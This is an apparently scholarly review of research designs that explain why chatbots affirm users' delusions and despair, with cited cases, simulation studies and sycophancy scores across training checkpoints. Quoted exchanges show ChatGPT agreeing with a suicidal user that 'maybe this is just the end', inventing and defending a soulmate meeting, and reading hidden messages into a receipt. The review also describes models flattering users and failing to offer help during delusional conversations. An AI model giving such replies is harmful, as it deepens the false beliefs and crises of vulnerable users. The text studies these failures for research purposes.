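# Research designs for finding out why chatbots validate delusions and despair

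## What has to be explained, and what counts as an answer

Journalists, clinicians and lawyers have collected cases in which chatbots built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, confirmed a user's delusion (a fixed belief that does not give way to contrary evidence) or endorsed a user's conclusion that life could not improve. A validation failure is a reply that affirms a delusional belief or a hopeless conclusion when the chatbot should have questioned it or pointed the user to help. Rival explanations include training that rewards agreement, the text that models learn from before that training, the influence of long conversations, product features such as memory, and the kind of people who use chatbots heavily. Why chatbots give these replies and whether the replies make anyone ill are separate questions, and answering one may not answer the other.

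### Two exchanges

Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter, was using ChatGPT for her scripts in the spring of 2025 when it began to write about her past lives, according to her account in NPR's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). It told her that her soulmate would be waiting at a bench in a nature preserve on 27 April. Small went to look beforehand and found no bench. ChatGPT replied that it had the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a beach a mile up the road. She asked it repeatedly whether any of this was real, and it never retracted its claims. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* recounts that she went to the beach and nobody came.

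Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother has sued OpenAI, and Futurism's *These Logs of ChatGPT Allegedly Driving a Suicidal Woman to Her Death* quotes the chat logs in the complaint. The day before her death, Carrier wrote that there was "no other way out". ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, replied that after hearing such a story it would probably feel the same, that "maybe this is just the end". No court has tested the allegations (Ridder, 2026, *New Brunswick woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter's death*).

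Any explanation has to account for a difference between the two cases. Carrier voiced the hopeless conclusion first, and the model agreed with it. Small says that she never asked for role play and never told ChatGPT that she had past lives. If she is right, the model introduced the belief and kept asserting it when she expressed doubts, which is hardly agreement in the ordinary sense. But she had a long-standing interest in New Age ideas, and earlier messages may have steered the model without her noticing. Carrier's logs also contain better replies. A month before her death, when she wrote about killing herself, ChatGPT answered, "You don't need to die." A good explanation therefore has to cover why a model validates at one point and not at another, as well as why it validates at all.

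### Validating a feeling and validating a belief

Guidance for mental health professionals on talking with people who hold delusions separates the feeling from the belief. González-Rodríguez and Seeman (2020), in *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, give the example of a patient with a delusion of theft who accuses the nursing staff. A clinician can sympathise about how terrible it is not to find something one wants, without agreeing that the staff stole it. Lakeman (2019) argues in *Advanced empathy* that the belief may have no basis in shared reality, but the feelings that come with it are real and need acknowledgement. He is wary of the old advice to new staff, "don't argue, don't reinforce", because in practice it leads them to change the subject.

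Clinicians call the better course non-collusive empathy. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) defines it as acknowledging the subjective reality of the experience, avoiding agreement with the delusion, and redirecting the person toward coping, safety and professional support. This includes emotional validation but rules out validating the belief.

The line is harder to draw with despair. "I feel that there is no way out" expresses a feeling, while "there is no way out" is a prediction, and a person in crisis may well mean both. In Global News' *'My daughter is gone'*, Carrier's mother described replies that slid from one to the other, validating her daughter's emotions "in a way that basically told her she was right" to feel abandoned and uncared for.

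A language model can validate a user's emotions without confirming a delusion, but some models usually do both. Aquilina and colleagues generated 4,200 simulated conversations with six models. A judge model, meaning a language model that scores replies against a written rubric, rated the replies separately for emotional validation and for confirmation of the delusion. When the four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, validated an emotion in a delusional conversation, they also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm 73 to 81 percent of the time. The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, confirmed delusions in fewer than 5 percent of their turns, and GPT-5.5 dismissed the user's emotions less than Claude did. The 73 to 81 percent figure should be treated with some caution because it depends on both ratings, and human annotators agreed much less about emotional validation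 than about confirmation of the delusion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.40 for validation and 0.77 for confirmation.

The clinical standard also has limits. González-Rodríguez and Seeman concede that clinicians have validated their recommendations only in individual patients and families and that rigorous trials are still missing. *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, an experimental paper on the same problem, describes how best to communicate about delusions as controversial. "Questioning" a belief also does not have to mean contradicting it. Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014), in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, recorded five psychiatrists with 14 patients and coded 296 of the psychiatrists' statements about delusions. Asking what the patient believed, and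 on what evidence, was among the most common approaches. Challenging the patient's logic often provoked defensiveness. A researcher who marks a reply as a validation failure is therefore applying a somewhat unsettled clinical consensus.

Agreement is a failure only when the claim does not warrant it, and the same condition applies to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to the user. Not every strange statement is a delusion, as Lakeman notes, and a patient who says someone took their purse is sometimes right. A model that contradicted every unusual claim would never wrongly validate one, but it would be wrong whenever the user was right. Researchers therefore learn little from only counting how often a model agrees. They also need conversations in which agreement, or at least sympathy, is the proper response.

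### How developers build a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and the research designs intervene at different ones.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text. The result is a base model, which only continues whatever text it receives. If someone writes that he is the messiah, it may continue with a disciple's reply, a sceptic's reply or more of his own message, since its training text contains examples of all three.

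Post-training covers everything that then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate written example replies, and with them a role and a tone. In preference training, people or a judge model compare replies to the same message, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r* such that

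P(a rater prefers reply A to reply B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. They then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot from the compared pairs themselves.

Nothing in that formula refers to truth. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, such replies will tend to score higher, even when they affirm a false belief. Aquilina and colleagues, citing earlier research, call sycophancy from preference training the primary mechanism by which chatbots reinforce delusions. Their experiment did not vary training, so it cannot confirm this.

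Deployment is the last stage. The model's parameters normally stay fixed from here on, but the text it works from changes. The developer puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation. A memory feature may add notes or extracts from earlier chats, and the conversation grows with every message. The model computes each reply from all of this text. Two people can therefore send the same sentence to the same model and get different answers, and a company can change how its chatbot treats delusions without retraining the model.

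### From training to harm

Training and deployment settings shape the model's reply, the reply can affect the user's belief, and that belief can lead to clinical harm such as a psychotic episode or a suicide attempt. Most designs test one link in this causal chain.

| Link | What researchers vary or compare | Designs that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to reply | The model's training, on the same conversations | Comparing checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training); training experiments |
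| Deployment to reply | Memory, system prompt, interface or the user's messages, on the same model | Simulated conversations; ablation (switching off one component to see what changes) |
| Reply to belief | What users write after different kinds of reply | Audits of real transcripts |
| Belief to harm | The course of illness in people whose beliefs a chatbot affirmed | Psychiatric case reports and case series |

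Two designs don't fit well in the table. Comparisons of chatbot users with non-users relate use to harm without examining the steps between them, and usually no one has read the chatbot's replies. Studies of model updates can provide evidence about several links, depending on what the researchers measure before and after the change.

Even a very clean result at one link in the chain doesn't establish anything about the next. Aquilina and colleagues measured replies, and they state explicitly that finding out whether such replies would worsen psychosis in a real person requires a prospective study with clinical oversight. The chain also loops, because a user whose belief has hardened writes a different next message, and the model replies to that. This is one reason it is so hard to tell from a long chat log whether the user was leading the model or the model was leading the user.

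### What it means to be the cause

To call something a cause is to make a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If memory causes validation failures, then the same conversations with memory switched off should contain fewer of them:

effect of memory = P(failure with memory) − P(failure without memory).

With models, researchers can come close to observing both sides of this subtraction. They can copy a model, give it the same conversation twice and change one thing. In one version of this, called replay, they feed the model a real conversation up to some user message and score its reply. But nobody can rerun Alice Carrier's last month with a different chatbot, so claims about harm to people have to rest on comparisons between groups who differ in other ways too.

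Conversations between a model and a user simulator (a second model instructed to play the user) fall somewhere in the middle. Aquilina and colleagues tested several instructions meant to make models safer. Because the simulated user reacted to every reply, the conversations diverged after the opening turns, so later differences reflected both the instruction and the path the conversation had taken. The researchers recommend replaying frozen histories as a stronger design.

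A cause that is sufficient in an experiment may not be the one that operated in a product. Suppose a team rewards a model for agreeing with users and it starts to confirm delusions. The team has shown that a reward of that strength can produce validation failures in that model, but not why GPT-4o confirmed Carrier's despair. Months of accumulated conversation, stored memories, or patterns learned in pretraining might have been enough. Aquilina and colleagues face the same problem in explaining their most striking result, the gap between the open-weight models and the two proprietary ones. They suggest that the companies behind the proprietary models may have used preference data that rewards comfort without collusion, but they call the gap only "consistent with" a training-data explanation and accept that other differences probably contribute.

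Removing a component can mislead in the opposite direction. If a reward for agreement and a long conversation can each produce the failure alone, shortening the conversation won't prevent it while the reward remains, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that conversation length played no part. To find what caused the failure in a particular product, researchers would ideally have the deployed model, its earlier checkpoints and its settings at the time. OpenAI has those for GPT-4o.

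### How comparisons go wrong

Internal validity is the degree to which a difference found in a study was caused by what the researchers varied. To achieve it, Aquilina and colleagues simulated each of 30 invented users twice, with the same distress instructions both times and a delusion added in only one version. The control was imperfect because adding a delusion can also change other things about a message, so they ran further checks on the wording.

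External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the study. Those simulated conversations stopped after 16 turns, while NPR reported that Small was soon spending more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT.

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both chatbot use and the outcome. It is central to the dispute over Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who confided in ChatGPT and died by suicide. In PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*, his family's lawyer said that the chatbot "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". OpenAI answers that he showed risk factors for suicide long before he began to use it. Both statements could be true. Earlier suicidal thoughts might have led both to his use of the chatbot and to his death, or the validation might have caused a death that his earlier risk alone would not have. A single case can't show which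 explanation is right.

Reverse causation means the illness leads to heavy chatbot use. People in the early days of a manic episode may sleep very little and spend their nights typing to a chatbot, so a survey a week later would find that heavy users are more often manic.

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because harm occurred. Ridder reports that Carrier's lawyers count 18 similar lawsuits against OpenAI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but dividing the lawsuits by the users would not give a risk, because nobody knows how many users had conversations like Carrier's and came to no harm, or how many families lost someone and never sued. The same limit applies to clinical case reports and to the chat logs of 19 users that one research group has coded. It also affects simulations. Aquilina and colleagues modelled their invented users on 40 published cases of chatbot-reinforced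 delusion, so they tested the models on users resembling people who had already been harmed.

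## The rival explanations and what each predicts

Six explanations for validation failures are in circulation:

- Preference training: raters like replies that agree with the user, and training turns their taste into the model's habit.
- Earlier training: the model picks up the habit from pretraining text and from the example replies in SFT.
- Conversation: user and model take up each other's claims, and both drift.
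- Product choices: memory, a friendly persona and the pursuit of engagement make a model validate where it otherwise would not.
- Failure to act: the model can identify distress, but its reply neither questions the belief nor points to help.
- The user's illness: people who are already ill, or becoming ill, bring the delusional content with them and use chatbots more.

People who hold these views disagree about which explanation matters most, and so about what a company should change. Few of them claim that only one is right.

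### Preference training

A rater comparing two replies to a user's false claim may prefer the one that goes along with it to the one that corrects it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives two possible reasons. The agreeable reply may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the claim is false, or the rater may share the user's mistake. The paper cites a study by Sharma and colleagues, first released in 2023, which found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

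Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this a proxy failure. A company wants replies that serve the user's long-term wellbeing, but it trains on something like thumbs-up ratings, which record what pleased someone at that moment.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The paper's mathematics implies that training on such a reward makes a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, which are the majority. Trivia questions are also very different from delusions. For a message like Alice Carrier's, the preference for agreement could be much stronger,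 or absent.

Shapira and colleagues further conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as happens if a company trains on thumbs-up clicks from its own users. A user with a delusion would then be judging whether the model should have questioned it.

### Earlier training

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that dialogue models echo the views their users state. Most researchers have since blamed preference training, but they rarely tested models from before that stage, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). Yang and colleagues tested these earlier versions in three families of small models whose developers publish their checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training.

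One reason may be that the models saw far more examples in SFT than in preference training, between 7 and 43 times as many by Yang and colleagues' estimate. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, and ranked the training datasets by how strongly they evoked it. The top four were SFT datasets in all three model families. Datasets built around personas tended to rank high, and the highest-ranked datasets contained a lot of subjective, positive language, such as "pleased" and "glad". A model that has imitated many replies in this tone may well learn to respond with approval to whatever the user writes. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of data may be more to blame than users' preferences.

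They acknowledge a weak point in their argument. Frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizeable share of the SFT examples. One company's model could therefore have picked up the habit from raters' preferences, and another could have learned it from that model's replies during SFT. A comparison of the second model's checkpoints would then trace the habit to SFT, even though it began in the first model's preference training. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to repeat SFT with examples that no preference-trained model had written.

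### Conversation

Both training accounts assume the model has the habit before the conversation starts. Dohnány and colleagues, a group that includes practising psychiatrists, argue that these accounts leave out the interaction between user and chatbot. In what they call bidirectional belief amplification, a user mentions a suspicion, and a chatbot with some tendency to agree affirms it in fluent, confident prose. The user becomes surer and states the suspicion more strongly in the next message, which pushes the model's next reply further in the same direction. They argue that this loop creates a risk that neither the user nor the chatbot would create alone.

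In a 2025 preprint, Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations to show that a feedback loop of paranoia can form between a user and a chatbot. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot, over ten turns. Each conversation opened with the user worrying that colleagues had left them out of a lunch on purpose. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were at the start, and the chatbot took one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. The coefficients were 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user, after controlling for each side's own earlier paranoia and the pairing of personas.

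This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia because a long conversation might produce such behaviour, but that is the claim in dispute. The same model also played both parts and did the rating. Dohnány and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and accept that it can reveal little about human minds.

The title of their paper refers to a rare psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classical description a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This objection applies more to the label than to the feedback loop, which only requires a model whose replies follow the user's messages.

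Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, work out the user's half of the loop mathematically. They ask whether a chatbot that merely agrees could lead a perfectly rational person into a false belief. Their imaginary user is unsure about a fact *H*, for example whether vaccines are safe (*H* = 1) or dangerous (*H* = 0). In truth *H* = 1. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

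1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she thinks it 70 percent likely that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
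4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

In the basic version, the user assumes that the bot is always impartial, so each report of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. If she starts at 50 percent, one report takes her to 60 and two more take her to 77. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve, she is past 99 percent, Chandra and colleagues' threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral. The feedback arises because the more strongly she believes vaccines are dangerous, the more often she says so, and the more often the bot backs her up.

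Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot and significantly more common with one that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies. When the bot was always sycophantic, half the users ended up convinced of the falsehood. The other half became certain of the truth, but for no better reason, because an always-sycophantic bot's reports carried no information. The researchers also tested a bot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled some users too, but fewer at every level of π. So in this model, agreeing with the user does harm beyond that of the false information.

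They then tried two remedies. The first was to forbid invention, so that the bot could only select among true items. Spirals became less common but did not stop, because the bot could still choose evidence that supported the user's false belief. Under the model's settings, when the user voices that belief, an impartial bot reports evidence for it 40 percent of the time, while a bot that can choose between two true items finds at least one that supports it 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²).

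The second remedy was to warn the user that the bot might be sycophantic, so that she estimated π as she went along. This helped a good deal, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot. At higher values, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it. A sycophantic bot that selected true facts was more dangerous to a warned user than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues connect these results with Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men carried on even after they came to suspect their chatbots of flattery.

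The model includes no language model and no people. It proves that agreement could be enough to produce a false belief, but not that it was enough for Torres. The imaginary user hears only from the bot and starts out undecided, though few people are undecided about whether the universe is real. Starting her closer to the truth lowers the rates but doesn't change the pattern. Chandra and colleagues also describe this user, an ideal reasoner, as an upper bound on how robust people can be. That seems too strong for the basic version, in which she is wrong about what kind of bot she is talking to, so a stubborn person who ignored the bot would be safer.

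The two accounts disagree about whether the model's behavior changes during a conversation. In Chandra and colleagues' equations, the bot's level of sycophancy, π, stays constant and only the user's belief changes. In Dohnány and colleagues' loop, the accumulated conversation also changes the model's replies. Replaying a late message with and without the conversation history can distinguish the two accounts. Dohnány and colleagues' account implies more failures with the history, while a fixed π implies the same rate with or without it.

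Writing style provides some indirect evidence. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the model adapted to the user's language mostly at the start, while users gradually picked up some of the model's habits. If beliefs worked the same way, most of the later drift would be in the user's beliefs. But matching a user's pronoun use is different from accepting their delusion, so beliefs may not follow this pattern.

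### Product choices

Dohnány and colleagues use the term companionship-reinforcing behaviours for traits including flattery, human-like mannerisms, replies that deepen a user's isolation, and tactics for keeping the user talking. Companies partly choose how to balance these behaviours against firmer boundaries, such as telling the user to speak to another person, and they make that choice under commercial pressure to increase engagement. Replika and Character AI sell chatbots explicitly designed to stand in for human company.

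Critics mention memory more specifically than any other feature. Geo News' *Emerging crisis of 'AI Psychosis'* argues that a chatbot that brings up paranoid or grandiose themes from earlier chats can mimic ideas of reference, the experience that unrelated things carry a personal message, and so make a delusion seem more coherent. The argument rests on plausibility and doesn't depend on the model being unusually agreeable.

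One media report that Augustin and colleagues collected illustrates such tailoring. A man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt. It answered "Great eye" and claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. The model needed facts about his life to produce that list. It could have drawn them from a memory feature or from earlier in the same conversation, and an outsider reading the exchange could not tell which.

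It may also matter that chatbot conversations have no natural stopping point. Augustin and colleagues observe that a human listener eventually gets tired or irritated, whereas a chatbot can keep exploring a worrying idea indefinitely. They mention a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking with a chatbot. A company could set a limit, so some of what looks like the effect of a long conversation is also the effect of the company's decision not to set one.

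Engagement targets are harder to classify. If a company uses them to choose reminders, voices or a default persona, they belong here. If it also rewards the model during training for replies that bring users back, the targets also act through preference training, and switching off features in the finished product won't reveal that effect.

### Failure to act

A model may have learned how to respond to a person in danger and still not do it. Aquilina and colleagues found that their models detected distress about equally often with and without a delusion in the conversation, but pointed the user to help up to 4.5 times less often when there was one. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B responded to a disclosure of self-harm with concern and a safety message. When the simulated user made the same disclosure as part of a delusion, the model called the self-harm meaningful.

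Dohnány and colleagues offer one possible reason. Models behave most predictably on text that resembles their training data, and people in psychosis or mania sometimes write in a disorganised way that safety training may hardly cover. They speculate that such language could accidentally jailbreak a model, or get past its safeguards. The filters that companies add afterwards mainly detect overt statements, such as an explicit threat of suicide, and are less likely to catch a slowly hardening belief.

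A model with a general tendency to agree should go along with hopeless and delusional conclusions alike. If instead a delusional story disables a response the model would otherwise give, failures should be concentrated in delusional conversations. Carrier's case fits this second explanation badly, because she wrote about suicide in plain words and no delusion was involved, although ChatGPT had answered her properly a month before.

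The explanation is also less complete than the others because it identifies where the reply goes wrong but not how the model came to make that error. Someone who blames preference training can accept all of Aquilina and colleagues' findings and say that the model learned from the reward to accept the user's premises.

### The user's illness

Chatbots might simply be the latest technology to appear in delusions. Augustin and colleagues recount that patients have believed radios, televisions and satellites were controlling them, and nobody concludes that radio causes psychosis. OpenAI has reported that 0.07 percent of its weekly users show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, but a service of that size would have many users in the middle of an episode whatever its chatbot replied.

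There are also good reasons to expect ill people to use chatbots more. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are lonelier and more isolated on average, and that someone with social anxiety can talk to a chatbot without risking rejection. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which would make an agreeable reply more persuasive to them than to others. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a simulation study of delusion reinforcement, states that many of the reported cases involve a pre-existing mental health condition.

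Many of the people in these cases had a history of mental illness, but by no means all did. Torres, for example, had none. Augustin and colleagues borrow a distinction between an "amplifier" role, in which the chatbot worsens existing symptoms, and a "catalyst" role, in which new symptoms appear in a previously healthy person. A catalyst case counts against the illness explanation only if the person was healthy beforehand, which is difficult to establish afterwards. A first psychotic episode may also begin by coincidence while someone is using a chatbot. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* adds that no one knows the diagnosis for most of the people in the published cases.

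Some researchers think more than one explanation can be true. One told Scientific American, for the article *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that AI can set off the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions.

### Why several can be true together

The number of validation failures that a user meets depends on two things:

failures = messages that call for questioning or help × P(failure | such a message).

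Illness raises the first factor. Someone in a manic episode sends more delusional messages, so their chat log will contain more failures than a healthy person's even if the model treats both in exactly the same way. The other five explanations concern the second factor, the model's tendency to validate a given message. (The conversation account touches both, since a user whose belief has hardened sends more such messages.)

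The user's illness cannot explain the second factor by itself. Aquilina and colleagues tested each model with invented users who had the same delusions. The four open-weight models confirmed the delusions in 41 to 61 percent of turns and the two proprietary models rarely did, so the difference must come from the models.

Illness is a serious rival to the chatbot's replies as an explanation for harm, as in the dispute over Adam Raine, but the two can also combine to cause it. An agreeable chatbot might be dangerous only to people who are already vulnerable. In that case, removing either the illness or the replies would have prevented the harm.

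### Where the predictions part

The table shows what each explanation predicts for each research design. Within a row, cells with the same symbol († or ‡) predict the same result, so that result can't decide between those explanations. A dash means the explanation makes no particular prediction. The conversation column follows Dohnány and colleagues' version, in which the model's replies change along with the user's beliefs.

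Switching off memory gives the most ambiguous result. It removes a product feature, the traces of earlier conversations and any delusion stored in those traces, so three explanations predict an improvement. Model updates are nearly as ambiguous for outsiders, because a company may change the reward, the example replies and the system prompt in one release.

| Design | Preference training | Earlier training | Conversation | Product choices | Failure to act | User's illness |
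|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing checkpoints | Failures jump after preference training | Failures are common before preference training | Failures rise with length at every stage | Few failures at any stage without the features | Models identify distress at stages where they still fail | – |
| Training experiments | Rewarding agreement adds failures | Changing the SFT examples matters more than changing the reward | Long chats still go wrong after either change | – | Training models to act on distress helps, even with the old reward | – |
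| Replay with and without the history | Same rate either way † | Same rate either way † | More failures with the history ‡ | – | More failures if the history contains a delusion ‡ | – |
| Switching memory off | Little change † | Little change † | Fewer failures ‡ | Fewer failures ‡ | Fewer failures, if memory held the delusion ‡ | – |
| Transcripts from companion apps and general assistants | No gap if both run the same model † | No gap if both run the same model † | More failures in companion apps, where chats run longer ‡ | More failures in companion apps ‡ | – | More failures in companion apps, which attract more isolated users ‡ |
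| Model updates and rollbacks | Failures shift with the update † | Failures shift with the update † | – | Failures shift with the update † | – | Rates of illness stay flat |
| Audits of real transcripts | Chatbot agrees from the first message † | Chatbot agrees from the first message † | Delusional content grows as the chat goes on ‡ | Failures cluster where stored details reappear | Chatbot acknowledges distress but offers no help | Delusional content grows as the chat goes on ‡ |
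| Psychiatric case reports | – | – | Beliefs harden over weeks of chatting, even in healthy people | – | – | Symptoms come before heavy use |
| Comparing users with non-users | – | – | Heavy users fall ill more often † | – | – | Heavy users fall ill more often †, but not once researchers adjust for earlier illness |

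## Comparing base and post-trained models to find the training stage responsible

If preference training teaches a chatbot to validate delusions and despair, a copy saved just before that stage should validate them much less. Researchers can test this when a developer publishes its checkpoints, the copies of a model saved after each training stage. They give the same prompts to every checkpoint of one model, from pretraining to release, and see at which stage validation increases. Training for each checkpoint starts from the parameters of the one before, so a clear difference between consecutive checkpoints must come from the training between them. The design does not reveal which part of that training mattered, because the data, the method and the number of examples all change together. Few developers publish their checkpoints, so the evidence comes from open models that are probably much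 smaller than GPT-4o.

### Getting an answer from a base model

The base model is the hardest one to test in this comparison because it continues text rather than answering a user. Yang and colleagues had this problem when they showed models Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. Other Reddit users had blamed the poster in every case. The base version of OLMo 3 sided with the poster on 99.7 percent of the posts, and the base version of SmolLM3 did so on 0.2 percent. Neither figure measures sycophancy, because each base model gave almost the same one-word verdict whatever the post said.

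Completion prompts are the simplest remedy. The researcher writes "Question:", the user's text and then "Answer:", so that a reply is the natural continuation. Yang and colleagues did this, and many of the continuations were still unusable. They kept only replies that were fluent and addressed the user's situation, and 15 to 48 percent of the base models' replies passed, compared with more than 90 percent for most later checkpoints. This filter raised the share of advice replies in which OLMo 3's base model comforted the user from 26 to 47 percent, because it removed rambling replies that offered no comfort. The replies that passed may also be unrepresentative of the rest.

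Another remedy is to write the opening of the reply and have the model continue it. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, used such prefilled replies to find out why Google's Gemma models write despairing replies when users keep rejecting their answers. They took 20 distressed replies from a post-trained Gemma, half to numerical puzzles and half to ordinary text questions. They cut every reply at the first emotional words, and made a second, much shorter fragment from each puzzle reply by cutting it after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude Sonnet then paraphrased the fragments so that Gemma's style would not bias the comparison. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each wrote 50 continuations of every fragment.

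The three base models behaved similarly. Post-training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. In continuations from the early cut, strong distress appeared in 6 percent of post-trained Gemma's, 2 percent of base Gemma's, and none of post-trained Qwen's or OLMo's.

Soligo and colleagues measured distress in the model's own words, not how it treats a user's beliefs, but their method would also work for studying the validation of delusions. Cutting a reply off early and having the model continue it would test whether the model starts to affirm a delusion. Cutting it off after the affirmation has begun would test whether the model keeps affirming it. If the fragments all came from unusually bad replies, though, the measured rates of affirmation would not describe ordinary use.

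With multiple-choice questions, a researcher can measure the probability that the model gives to each answer letter as the next token, without needing a written reply. This works on every checkpoint, including those that can't chat. The drawback is that multiple-choice questions don't resemble the messages that people in crisis send.

### Three model families, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues ran three published tests on Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.

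- SycEval uses maths and medical questions. A user argues for a wrong answer, either after the model has answered correctly or in a note before the question. The arguments range from a plain statement to an invented journal article. The score is the share of correct answers that turn wrong.
- The Perez opinion test, from the 2022 work by Perez and colleagues, gives the model a short biography in which a user states a view, and then asks for the model's own. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50 percent is neutral.
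- ELEPHANT asks for advice on personal problems and disputes. A judge model, GPT-4o, marks whether each reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise.

The table gives the scores in percent. Higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
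| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four and left one unchanged. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, so the effect seems to depend on how a developer carries out preference training.

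The largest single rise after SFT was OLMo 3's gain of 11.7 points on the opinion test during its last training stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This stage is separate from preference training and rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Neither of the two training explanations predicts the rise.

The tests also give different results for SFT. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, SFT lowered the SycEval score and raised the ELEPHANT score, while in SmolLM3 it raised both. SmolLM3 had an extra stage before SFT, called mid-training, after which its SycEval score was only 24.5 percent. SFT brought it back up to 53.4 percent. Whether sycophancy arises in SFT therefore depends on the kind of sycophancy and on the model.

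### Comforting the user and accepting the premise

ELEPHANT comes closest to the situation of a vulnerable user, because people write to the model about their lives and their questions have no single correct answer. Its average score rises steeply at SFT in all three model families, but that average combines behaviours that clinicians would judge very differently. Comforting someone validates a feeling, which is often right, while accepting the premise of their question is closer to validating a belief. The next table shows these two behaviours separately for the 3,027 advice questions, as percentages of fluent and relevant replies.

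| Behaviour | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user | SmolLM3 | 37 | 81 | 76 |
| Comforts the user | OLMo 3 | 47 | 84 | 89 |
| Comforts the user | Tülu 3 | 44 | 65 | 61 |
| Accepts the premise | SmolLM3 | 91 | 91 | 95 |
| Accepts the premise | OLMo 3 | 94 | 90 | 82 |
| Accepts the premise | Tülu 3 | 92 | 96 | 96 |

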